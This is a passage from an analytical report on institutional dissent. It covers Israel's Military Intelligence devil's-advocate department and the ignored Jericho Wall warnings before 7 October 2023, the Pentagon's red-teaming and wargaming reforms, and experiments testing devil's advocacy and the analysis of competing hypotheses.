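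The other agencies did set up research branches, but JPPI's *Israel's Intelligence Agencies and Military Need More Civilian Oversight* argues that little changed in practice because Military Intelligence remained by far the largest agency and controlled the satellites. Israel only ever adopted such reforms in part. Roll blames institutional resistance and politicians' lack of resolve in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, the summary of the 2025 paper *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*

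### The control department

Military Intelligence also set up a control department to criticize its own work. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is a phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The film *World War Z* (2013) presents a more dramatic version of the arrangement, in which an Israeli official explains that when nine advisers agree, the tenth has to disagree.

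Much of what outsiders know about the department comes from a history by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023). The three writers dislike the department's official name because it sounds mechanical and, in Hebrew, shares a root with "criticism", which suggests a pedant judging with hindsight. They don't much like "devil's advocate" either and would prefer "red team". *Intelligence Supervision*, a long review from the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, summarises their account of how the department works.

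The department is small. Tamir Hayman, a recent head of Military Intelligence, decided to make it a civilian body, although press reports call its 2023 head an officer. By most accounts, its staff have access to the same intelligence as the analysts they criticise, but in practice they cannot read it all. According to the book, the flood of data has widened the gap between the department and the rest of the directorate, both in time to read the material and in specialist knowledge. The staff may also not know what was said in meetings they did not attend.

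The department sends its papers to the head of Military Intelligence, who is its most important reader and whose estimates it disputes. It can also send them to senior commanders and ministers, as it did in September 2023. INSS reports that the department's influence has varied with how much the head of Military Intelligence trusted the department's chief.

The book repeatedly describes two difficulties. Analysts often write estimates too vague to challenge, such as "Hamas is deterred", without specifying what Hamas would have to do to prove them wrong. The department is also supposed to unsettle people, and analysts who feel attacked may stop including it in their discussions. The book therefore recommends more dialogue and less confrontation, which should keep the department better informed but may also make its warnings less unsettling.

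The paper judges the department by whether it makes analysts compete and defend their assumptions, rather than by whether its dissents come true. This is a reasonable standard for people whose duty is to argue the opposite case, and by it the department may have done its job in 2023.

Kuperwasser (2007) explains in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that Military Intelligence began to offer ministers policy recommendations alongside its estimates as part of reforms in the late 1990s. This probably made the devil's advocate unit's job harder, because anyone who disputed the estimate behind a recommended policy was also disputing the policy. Kuperwasser acknowledges that intelligence officers need some distance from decision-makers to avoid bias.

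Attempts to create similar departments in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had little success. This mattered because the Shin Bet also monitored Gaza. According to Lawfare, the Shin Bet's own inquiry after the attack recommended that it concentrate on terrorism and leave warnings of war to the army.

### Four warnings in three weeks

The head of the control department says he gave four warnings in September 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on them. He sent notes to senior decision-makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September. He also spoke at Military Intelligence's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of the directorate the next day.

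He claimed that Hamas would soon start a confrontation with Israel, mainly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. Hamas could see both developments worsening its situation.

The passages that The Times of Israel quotes from the warning do not mention an invasion. A reader who fully believed them would have expected a fight with Hamas, which most senior officers took to mean rockets. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, a reconstruction based largely on unnamed sources and reported testimony, says the General Staff saw Gaza's arsenal of about 15,000 rockets as the main threat. The natural response would have been to add missile interceptors, not infantry along the fence. The department's head was right on the question he chose to dispute, but his warning would have done little to protect the villages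 near Gaza.

The account rests on a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, when he had a strong reason to show that he had spoken up. But he gave exact dates and said that the notes went to many people, so dozens of readers could have contradicted him if he had made them up.

In the weeks before the attack, the army also set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, including the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. They reported at the end of September and, according to Ynet, largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was behaving pragmatically. By then, generals could also read the devil's advocate unit's dissent from that view. The red teams' further conclusions were due in November.

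Campaigners used freedom of information law to obtain four warning documents that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu received in 2023. His office told The Jerusalem Post that the documents mention Hamas twice, both times in assessments that it did not want to attack from Gaza. The office has an interest in how the warnings are described, but its account fits what the analysts believed.

### Who had seen Jericho Wall

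By then the army had held Hamas's invasion plan for more than a year. It had obtained a detailed version in 2022 and codenamed it "Jericho Wall". The plan called for Hamas to overrun the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and attack the bases and communities behind it.

Israel had been receiving earlier versions of the plan for years. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ*, an Arabic account of the Israeli broadcaster Kan's report, dates the first intelligence about such a plan to 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the army issued instructions to study the threat, but no significant preparations followed. Felesteen's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ*, a fuller text of the same account, adds that Hamas updated the plan in 2019 and that in May 2022 the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis of the latest version, with maps.

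What each person knew comes almost entirely from leaks:

| Person | What they reportedly knew |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister for most of the period | Heard of an early version in 2018 |
| Heads of Military Intelligence, Southern Command and the Operations Directorate | Saw the 2022 version, but did not know of earlier ones |
| Herzi Halevi, chief of staff from January 2023 | Learned of the plan in late October 2023 |
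| Shlomi Binder, head of the Operations Division | Received no briefing on it before the attack |

Halevi's case is odd, because he had run both Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Binder's is stranger, because his division is part of the Operations Directorate, which held two discussions of the plan in 2022. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*, which draws on a classified army probe, reports that Binder knew only of a scenario with at most two infiltrations and up to 70 attackers. Southern Command's worst case had six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers, but thousands crossed on 7 October.

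Neither discussion in 2022 led to reinforcements, because no new intelligence had come in. That November, Southern Command devoted one page of a roughly 60-page document to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid" rather than an "invasion".

The Israeli officers who discounted the plan had some reason to, because armies write many plans that they never carry out. Most senior officers took this one as a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build. Even Raad Saad, who drew up the plan for Hamas, opposed using it because he expected Israel to destroy Gaza in response, and he lost his post over it.

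The 2022 document alone may have been wishful thinking, but a plan that Hamas kept revising for five or six years is more likely to be one it meant to carry out. Sources told Ynet that if senior commanders had known this history, Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border. Comparing the versions would have revealed the history, and the control department could have done that if it had known about them and had the time.

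### The warrant officer's evidence

V, a warrant officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, followed the Jericho Wall plan most closely. (Some accounts call her a sergeant.) She had translated it into Hebrew. Ynet's *3 שנים אחרי, הנגדת ו' סוף-סוף קיבלה הכרה מצה"ל*, from October 2026, describes how she recognised the plan in Hamas's training.

On 11 July 2023 V wrote to colleagues about an exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's assault troops, had held on 25 May in front of senior observers. The troops practised shooting down a fighter jet and two helicopters, killing the survivors of a crash, and capturing a kibbutz and a military academy. V pointed out that the verse they shouted to one another was the one that opened the plan.

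V's colleagues usually answered that Hamas was building up its forces. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", in an exchange that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research centre, quotes at the start of a paper. According to Israel National News, V wrote that she found it hard to believe anyone would hold an exercise on that scale for something imaginary. The Gaza Division circulated a more detailed memo on 19 September. JNS's *IDF knew weeks before Oct. 7 of Hamas plan* repeats Israeli press reports that the memo described a mass raid in which Hamas would take at least 200 hostages.

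Under pressure from V, the division discussed its warning system on 26 September, but did not invite her. She had assembled evidence of 11 Nukhba exercises and eight larger ones. Before the meeting, she told the participants that analysts had fully studied only four of them, and that about 90 per cent of the recordings had received no more than a first hearing, apparently because there were too few staff. She and her commander wrote that Hamas was already rehearsing the plan, and that Israel's existing sources might not give enough notice to stop it. Others on the division's intelligence staff interpreted the same exercises as routine training for some distant future, and their view prevailed.

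Bereaved families and survivors have accused the division's intelligence officer of ignoring V. According to Ynet, however, he had proposed tracking Hamas's attack exercises, the source of the evidence he is accused of dismissing.

On the day of that discussion, the head of the control department, who had identified a motive for Hamas to attack, told senior officers at the annual assessment session that the group would soon fight. V, who had the plan and evidence of rehearsals, had no seat even at the divisional meeting. No published account suggests that the two shared their information.

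### Inquiries by the army, about the army

Halevi ordered internal investigations in March 2024, according to The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7*, and the army began publishing findings in early 2025. The findings renewed calls for a wider political inquiry, according to *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025). Critics also doubted the investigators' independence. Israel Hayom's *The verdict is clear* (2025) objected that some had served for years with or under the commanders they were investigating, and some had made decisions on 7 October. The army replied that units always investigate their own operations and that outside reviewers could examine the results later.

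Eyal Zamir, who replaced Halevi in March 2025, appointed a committee chaired by Sami Turgeman, a retired general who had once led Southern Command, to check the work. Ynet reports that the committee took five months to review 25 investigations. According to the Jewish Chronicle, it graded five red, for unsatisfactory, and ten orange, because they established what had happened but did not identify the failures or the changes needed, which means the other ten passed. The committee named six main causes of the disaster, including a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall (Israel Today, 2025). *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'* (Connor, 2025) reports that Zamir dismissed or reprimanded several senior officers in November 2025.

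A separate review of Jericho Wall followed, headed by Roni Numa, another retired general (The Times of Israel, *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*). The review is external only in a limited sense, because Zamir commissioned it and he had led Southern Command when some of the early intelligence arrived. Numa may examine soldiers but not politicians, whom Turgeman's committee also left out.

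Numa described his early findings at a museum event in July 2026. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* quotes him as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." According to Kan's account of the review, as retold by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, the army had enough information but interpreted it through a fixed belief, which lasted under three chiefs of staff, that Hamas was deterred. Numa also criticised people in intelligence units who had thought that speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. V's unheard recordings suggest why the software appealed to them, but they could not have learned the source of the verse from a transcript.

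The panel had still not published its conclusions in early October 2026. Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who led one of the army's investigations, alleged in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* that the army was withholding them before an election because they would embarrass Zamir and Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff. He offered no proof and promised to release his own findings.

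Zamir closed the army's inquiries anyway on 4 October, at a conference of senior officers. He gave V a certificate for her warning and told the officers that the army must not allow "intellectual tyranny", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Her warning therefore has official confirmation, while the public evidence for the control department's warnings is still mainly its head's letter.

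### A filed dissent or a shared belief?

The department may have failed because its dissent had become routine. After fifty years, everyone knew that its staff's job was to argue the opposite case, so a reader could note the objection and set it aside. The letter mentions no reply to either note. The department's head spoke twice in two days, once in front of the head of Military Intelligence, but both times at regular meetings where nobody would have been surprised to hear him disagree.

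The army could count the department's past warnings about Gaza to settle whether his readers were wrong to discount him. A prediction of confrontation with Hamas told them little if the department made one every autumn, but if this was the first in years, they should have asked what had changed.

The other explanation is that no office could have changed a belief that people held at every level. This accounts for more of the evidence because it also covers V. She sincerely disagreed, and nobody could dismiss her dissent as an official duty. She also had far better evidence than the control department, but she still lost the argument. The case for doubting that Hamas was deterred also lost when the red teams examined it, although their job was to question that belief.

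A few people did not share this belief. V's commander agreed with her, as did one or two other junior officers, and by the summer Southern Command had begun to take the plan more seriously. In one discussion somebody suggested returning to it "after the holidays". The generals did not have to think a mass raid was likely to justify reinforcing the border. Even if a commander put the chance of one in the coming year at only 2 per cent, extra companies would have been worth paying for if the harm they could prevent in such a raid was more than 50 times their cost. To make that calculation he needed to know that the plan existed and how large an attack it described, and Halevi and Binder did not.

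The army has since adopted a similar approach. Under the lessons that Srugim's *הרמטכ"ל אייל זמיר* summarises, it will base its readiness on what an enemy can do rather than on what it thinks he intends. It will revise its scenarios every six months, and it has more than doubled its alert forces and reserves in every sector. This makes Israel less dependent on winning arguments about an enemy's intentions, but it is expensive. Israel also has several enemies with more capabilities than it can guard against at once, so someone will still have to decide which of them to take most seriously.

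## Building red teams and wargames into the Pentagon since 2003

Unlike Israel, which gave the job of dissent to one small office, the Pentagon tried to spread it across a whole department. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the secretary of defense, published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* in 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq. The board judged the department's record with red teams "mixed at best" and recommended using more of them.

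In a 2003 report, the Defense Science Board counted three kinds of group as red teams: people who play an enemy or competitor, devil's advocates, and advisory panels that give a leader independent judgement, such as the board itself. An organisation sets up each kind to challenge its own plans.

The board's members had seen red teams fail in several ways. Those who had served on red teams said they rarely received a clear objective. Some teams tried to work out what their sponsor wanted to hear. Others worked so far from the decision-makers that nobody had to respond to them, or lost their leaders' trust by leaking, as somebody did during the Team B exercise. The board thought the main difficulty was keeping a team independent while giving it enough contact with the people it was criticising.

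The Navy had managed this since the early 1970s with a team that looked for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. The team had steady funding and could see the details of the submarine programme. It reported to a senior official outside the programme who had the power to correct the problems the team found.

The missile-defence agency ran a cheaper and more inventive scheme, the Countermeasures Hands-On Program. For each project, it asked about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees to defeat American missile defences using ordinary commercial tools and no secret information. They built several working devices, some of which flew in tests. After more than a dozen projects, the board still could not tell whether the scheme had much effect on the missile-defence programme. One likely reason is that the young engineers, unlike the submarine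 team, had no powerful official waiting for their results.

The Air Force's red team told the board that it judged its success by whether its data had changed a development plan or a weapon purchase. In one example, the Air Force limited the first production run, and an upgrade then produced a better product. This measure is more demanding than counting red teams or reports, and it also suits the later reforms.

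The board wanted Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to issue a memorandum on red teaming, commission a guide to good practice, and have military colleges teach the subject. It also wanted him to create a few teams immediately. The most urgent team would study half a dozen countries and armed groups to work out what each had learned from watching the Americans fight in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The board also expected many of the new red teams to disappoint, because success depended more on an organisation's culture than on "attempts to institutionalize red teaming or putting someone in charge". The board drafted a memorandum for Rumsfeld assuring officials that red teams were "not an oversight function". This assurance may have made the teams more welcome, but it also left officials free to ignore them.

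### The school at Fort Leavenworth

The Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train red teamers. Bryce Hoffman, its first civilian graduate from outside government, dates the school to 2004 in Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006. The Army may have approved the school in 2004 and begun teaching there in 2006. According to Hoffman, a Pentagon team had studied the setbacks in Iraq and Afghanistan and blamed them on untested assumptions, a habit of ignoring contrary evidence, and arrogance after past victories.

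The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies taught critical thinking, empathy with other cultures, self-awareness and ways to prevent groupthink. Hoffman took the course for red-team leaders in 2015 with eleven Army officers, mostly majors, and one Air Force intelligence officer. Their instructor was a retired colonel who had planned the invasion of Iraq. For three months they read military history and psychology and practised techniques such as the pre-mortem.

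The Army's red-team handbook, whose preface OODA Loop reproduces, places red teams at every level from the combatant commands down to brigades. Red teaming also spread to the Navy, where Navy Warfare Development Command published the *Maritime Commander's Red Team Handbook* in 2011.

In May 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a doctrine note, *Command Red Team*. A command red team advises one commander and critiques operations while his staff is still planning them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note presents such teams as a check on complacency and groupthink and a way to see a problem from other people's point of view. The note aims to fit red teams into "joint functions and operations", as quoted by Inside Defense.

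A team inside the headquarters can question an assumption on the first day of planning, when it is still easy to change. But its members work for the commander whose plan they criticise, so they are easier to silence than the Navy's submarine team. A doctrine note could recommend red teams, but commanders still needed people to staff them, posts to put them in and a school to train them.

The British and NATO handbooks rely less on separate teams. The UK Ministry of Defence built its January 2013 guide around independent red teams, then replaced it in 2021 with a handbook about a "red team mindset" that anyone can adopt. NATO's handbook, which reached a second edition in December 2017 according to the University at Albany, uses NATO's broad definition of alternative analysis, which does not require a separate team. Both approaches suit small headquarters that cannot spare six people for a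 separate team. However, officers who adopt the mindset are still examining their own plan and may miss the same things they missed when writing it.

### The closure and the argument over it

In October 2020 Mark French, the director of the Leavenworth school, announced that the Army would withdraw the school's annual budget of $2.5 million on 1 October 2021 and spend the money on other priorities. Millennium Challenge had cost 100 times that amount. French said that after the cut the whole Defense Department would be unable to train red teamers. The Marine Corps had closed its own red-team school a couple of years earlier.

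Hoffman called the decision unfortunate and blamed President Donald Trump's diversion of Pentagon money to a border wall and his dislike of analysis that contradicted him. Coffee or Die Magazine described the closure as part of a wider shift towards preparing for war with Russia or China. The Army was also shutting its Asymmetric Warfare Group, which had applied lessons from recent wars. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer, told the magazine that the Army was repeating the mistake it made after Vietnam, when it decided it would never fight another counterinsurgency.

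In *On Red Team's Closure*, the blogger logos52, another graduate, calls the decision "100% justified". He values what he learned but says the methods took too much time and made leaders hesitate over unforeseen events. He would have kept about a fifth of the programme and turned it into quick drills that planners could use every day. He also thinks artificial intelligence can now produce alternative views easily, so judging them has become the harder part.

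Garri Hendell, writing in The Forge in August 2026, offers a less flattering reason for the Army's loss of interest. The Army had wanted red teams partly because it knew little about the societies it was occupying. Once it returned to preparing for large conventional battles, it thought it understood the problems it faced. Units at home base also spend most of their time on training tasks with clear goals, which give a red team little to do.

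Neither side offers much evidence about results. Hoffman, who sells red-team training, cites the raid on bin Laden as a decision that benefited from red teams. But the red team brought in late was less confident than the CIA's lead analyst that bin Laden was at the compound, and Obama approved the raid anyway. Logos52 does not name a decision that a red team delayed.

*Maximize Your Returns* reports that Army doctrine still requires planners to include red-team functions, and it recommends placing trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions. In September 2025, however, the Army removed the designated red-team posts from its divisions. Informal red teaming may continue in some units, according to Hendell, but it now depends on whether the commander wants it.

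### The wargaming revival

Wargaming had a more powerful sponsor in Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense. In a February 2015 memorandum, he wrote that the military's ability to wargame had "atrophied", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. A Pentagon review that year found that organisations were not sharing results with one another or passing them up to senior leaders. After Work issued a second memorandum in May, the Pentagon created a repository of wargame results, a group to align games with leaders' priorities, and an incentive fund of $10 million a year.

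Colonel Garrett Heath, whose Joint Staff division managed the fund and the repository, and the analyst Oleg Svet assessed both for West Point's Modern War Institute. The repository held more than 750 entries, including planned games, but had full reports on only a little over a hundred games. More than 800 officials had opened entries over 14,000 times, and 73 per cent of the views came from organisations that had not run the game they were reading about.

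The fund supported 54 games between May 2016 and August 2018. Heath and Svet write that 92 per cent matched the priorities of the National Defense Strategy, and that senior leaders received briefings on 52. The 92 per cent figure is weaker than it looks, because the strategy came out only in January 2018 and its priorities were China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorism, which Pentagon officials would probably have chosen anyway. The number of briefings doesn't measure whether leaders did anything differently as a result.

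Work had wanted games about the near, middle and distant future. Defense One (2022) reports that the services found the near-term games easiest, while the others lagged. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, criticizes an "explosion" of uncoordinated games, many of them based on bad data. Five years into the revival, a contributor to War on the Rocks wrote that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

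### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined wargames from 2017 to 2021. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that no central office oversaw them all. Officials used ten guides to good practice, including the British wargaming handbook, but the guides shared 13 basic principles, so using different ones did little harm.

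The incentives of the people running the games were a more serious problem. Officials told GAO that contractors might design a game to please the sponsor and win more work. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. The department's own staff might avoid a result that embarrassed their superiors. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said they could resist such pressure because their wargamers worked outside the sponsors' chain of command, much like the Navy's submarine team.

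Some outside organisations did not know enough about military operations to run a realistic game. One research centre was unaware of certain underwater capabilities that were vital to its game, so it could not judge the players' moves properly. People who could play the enemy well were also scarce, because the Pentagon usually borrowed them from intelligence agencies and had no standard training for them. In 2020 the Pentagon created another red team, in the defence secretary's office, to help it portray adversaries better.

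Organisations had to submit a game to the repository only if the incentive fund had paid for it. Some of the services' wargaming officials had never heard of the repository, and others thought it had closed. A voluntary record is a poor basis for judging how well wargames work, because the sponsor of an embarrassing game has good reason not to submit it.

The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. It has carried out three, according to GAO's tracking page, whose entries mostly date from December 2025. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have set standards for educating their wargamers. The Navy has also arranged intelligence support for the players who represent the enemy in its games, and in 2026 its war college developed a two-week introductory course. The Army plans similar training but says this depends on more money. All five recommendations addressed to the secretary of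 defense remain open, including those for a shared approach to data and a master calendar of games. The department had promised studies on both the data and its use of contractors, but has given GAO no update on either.

### Cuts at the top in 2025

On 13 March 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military competition since 1973. (It is not the "operational net assessment" of Millennium Challenge.) His memorandum reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). The office had cost $10 million to $20 million a year out of a Pentagon budget of $850 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). A spokesman said the Pentagon would rebuild it "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities"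 (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). It has since reopened with a smaller budget.

The office's defenders point to its warnings about China. CNAS (2025) recalls that its analysts expected a military challenge from China decades before most of Washington did. Like praise for the SIGMA games, this is weak evidence, because nobody has published a full list of the office's forecasts to compare with its best one. Its role in military planning is better evidence of influence. Small Wars Journal (2025) credits it with helping to develop Air-Sea Battle, a concept for combining air and naval forces. An office that must follow the department's current priorities may find it harder to tell a defense secretary that those priorities are wrong.

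In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half. That office independently assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it by law, so Hegseth could not close it on his own authority the way the Army had closed the Leavenworth school.

### Which reforms changed decisions?

By the Air Force red team's measure, the best documented success of the wargaming revival is a single game played by US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. The incentive fund paid for the game, which simulated a war in which an enemy attacked the command's operations. In April 2018 its commander told Congress that the game had revealed critical vulnerabilities and "drove changes in how we plan for attrition, cyber, mobilization". His testimony is the only public evidence, and he had directed the game himself.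 But he was admitting to weaknesses in his own command, and he had the authority to fix them.

The Marine Corps told GAO that wargames, exercises and other analysis support *Force Design 2030*, its plan to eliminate some units and reorganise others. Outsiders cannot tell how much the games contributed to the plan. But the Corps has promised to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days, which would let critics check whether the results support the cuts.

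The case for the Leavenworth school is harder to judge. The school trained people for headquarters across the armed forces, but its defenders do not name a plan that a graduate changed. That is weak evidence against the school, because a staff that corrects its plan after a red teamer objects has little reason to record that it did so. Before withdrawing the school's funding, the Army could have tested its effect in the large exercises it regularly runs for divisions, by assigning graduates to half the divisions and counting the faults each staff corrected before the exercise began.

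## What experiments show about devil's advocacy, structured techniques and role-play

The Army closed its red-team school without testing it, but psychologists and management researchers have tested several of the methods the school taught. They typically assign people at random to use a method or not, so any clear difference in results probably comes from the method. Most of their subjects were students, and few of the tasks had a right answer.

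### Assigned critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave small groups of MBA students a business case and one of three ways to decide what the company should do. In devil's advocacy, half the group wrote a recommendation and the other half criticized it until both halves could accept a revised version. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also wrote a rival recommendation based on opposite assumptions. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. Judges then rated each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

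Both kinds of organised argument produced better work than consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more willing to accept their group's decision. This is a drawback of organised argument for a brigade staff, whose members have to carry out the plan together the next day.

The advantage does not seem limited to students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers over several sessions, and again the groups that argued made better decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation. Groups that argued wrote better recommendations than their members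 had, on average, written alone, while consensus groups showed no clear gain from meeting.

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, it found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. In many of these studies, the comparison group received only an expert's recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both outperformed an expert's recommendation alone. But a critic who points out, for example, that a sales forecast uses old figures also gives the group new information, so a second expert's memo might have helped as much without opposing anyone.

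Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy works better. The 1986 study found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite with 25 groups, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer to write their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments with a business game, one on undergraduates and one on experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry did best, and its participants were also the most satisfied, so how much goodwill a group loses may depend on how the argument is run.

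Even the managers worked on a case about a company other than their own. A major who criticises a real plan may be criticising the officer who writes his annual evaluation, and none of these experiments measured whether that would make him hold back.

### Pretended and sincere disagreement

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether it matters if a group knows its critic is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her account of one experiment. Each participant joined what looked like a group of four deciding how much compensation to award in a legal case, but the experimenters had written the other three members' arguments beforehand. Two members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high award, and the participant believed either that he meant it or that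 the experimenter had told him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. Sincere dissent led people to consider both sides.

A follow-up experiment counted and graded participants' proposed solutions. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the position he had to argue, some knew that he disagreed, and some didn't know his view. Sincere dissent worked better than all three versions. Being assigned the role weakened the devil's advocate's effect even when he believed what he was saying. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

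Both the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate were fictitious, so these experiments isolate the effect of the label. They suggest that a warning from Israel's control department would make readers think less than the same words from an analyst with no duty to disagree. But Nemeth measured thoughts and proposals. People can think harder about a warning without acting on it, and V's warning about Hamas failed even though it was sincere.

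Other experiments on sincere disagreement used problems with a right answer. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams decided better when their members disagreed before the discussion. Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues later had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, dividing the facts so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups hardly ever found the best candidate when all their members began with the same wrong favourite, but they did so more often when members began in disagreement, even if every member's favourite was wrong. A dissenter can therefore help a staff even when mistaken, because arguing brings out facts that nobody would otherwise have mentioned.

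Evidence from workplace teams is less encouraging. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that those that disagreed more about their tasks tended to perform worse. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) examined two samples of top management teams and found that conflict had contradictory effects on decision quality and on members' acceptance of the decisions. However, nobody assigned these teams to argue, and a team may argue because it is already failing.

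### The matrix on trial

Intelligence analysts have taken part in trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix method applied earlier to Iraq's aluminium tubes. In the best-known early test, a 2008 study of 24 people by Lehner and colleagues, the method reduced the tendency to favour a first guess among people with no analytic experience, but not among experienced analysts, who were less prone to it to begin with. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that 24 people divided among four conditions is too few for any of the findings to be dependable.

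Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a stronger trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, most fairly new to the job. Half took a half-day course in the method and then used it, while the others worked however they liked and took the course afterwards. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him, such as his age and the languages he spoke. Probability theory gives the Conda a 46 per cent chance, the Dengo 31, the Bango 15 and the Acanda 8.

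| Result | Analysts using the method | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average total of their four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error for each tribe | 26 points | 21 points |

The last two rows come from a questionnaire that the same analysts filled in afterwards. The four probabilities should have added up to 100.

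The method left out the tribes' sizes, which was a serious handicap. The Acanda are 5 per cent of the population and the Conda 30 per cent. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population measures how well the twelve facts alone fit it, and gives about 1.6 for the Acanda and 1.5 for the Conda. An analyst who looked only at those facts would have had no good reason to prefer the Conda, even though there are six times as many of them.

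Just five of the 25 analysts followed the method's rule to count only the evidence against each explanation. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which is usually more sensible. A supporter of the method could cite this in its defence, but these analysts had just taken the course and had written instructions in front of them. Analysts with a deadline are unlikely to follow the rules more closely.

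The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 25 people in each group, it could have missed an effect of 25 percentage points on the success rate in either direction. Sixteen of the analysts in the comparison group also drew a matrix without being asked, so the trial partly compared the official method with the analysts' own versions of it.

The method's one clear benefit was that analysts who used it were much better at judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of each fact's usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the analysts who rated the facts best were no more accurate about the tribe.

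Dhami and colleagues see no reason why the method would do better on real intelligence, which is less clear than a table of percentages. That is debatable, because a technique for organising evidence adds little when the evidence is already organised. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested the method with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian university graduates recruited online. The graduates used background checks and reports from informants of varying reliability to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who did not.

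Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. The overlapping rows in the tubes matrix make the same mistake easy.

Two more studies appeared in 2024. In the first, 161 students and staff at a British university were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the explanations ran down the side of the table than when they ran across the top, where the official method puts them. In the second, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had no training in the method worked on similar problems. About two thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. This habit, which the method is meant to correct, may therefore be less common among analysts than the method's designers assumed.

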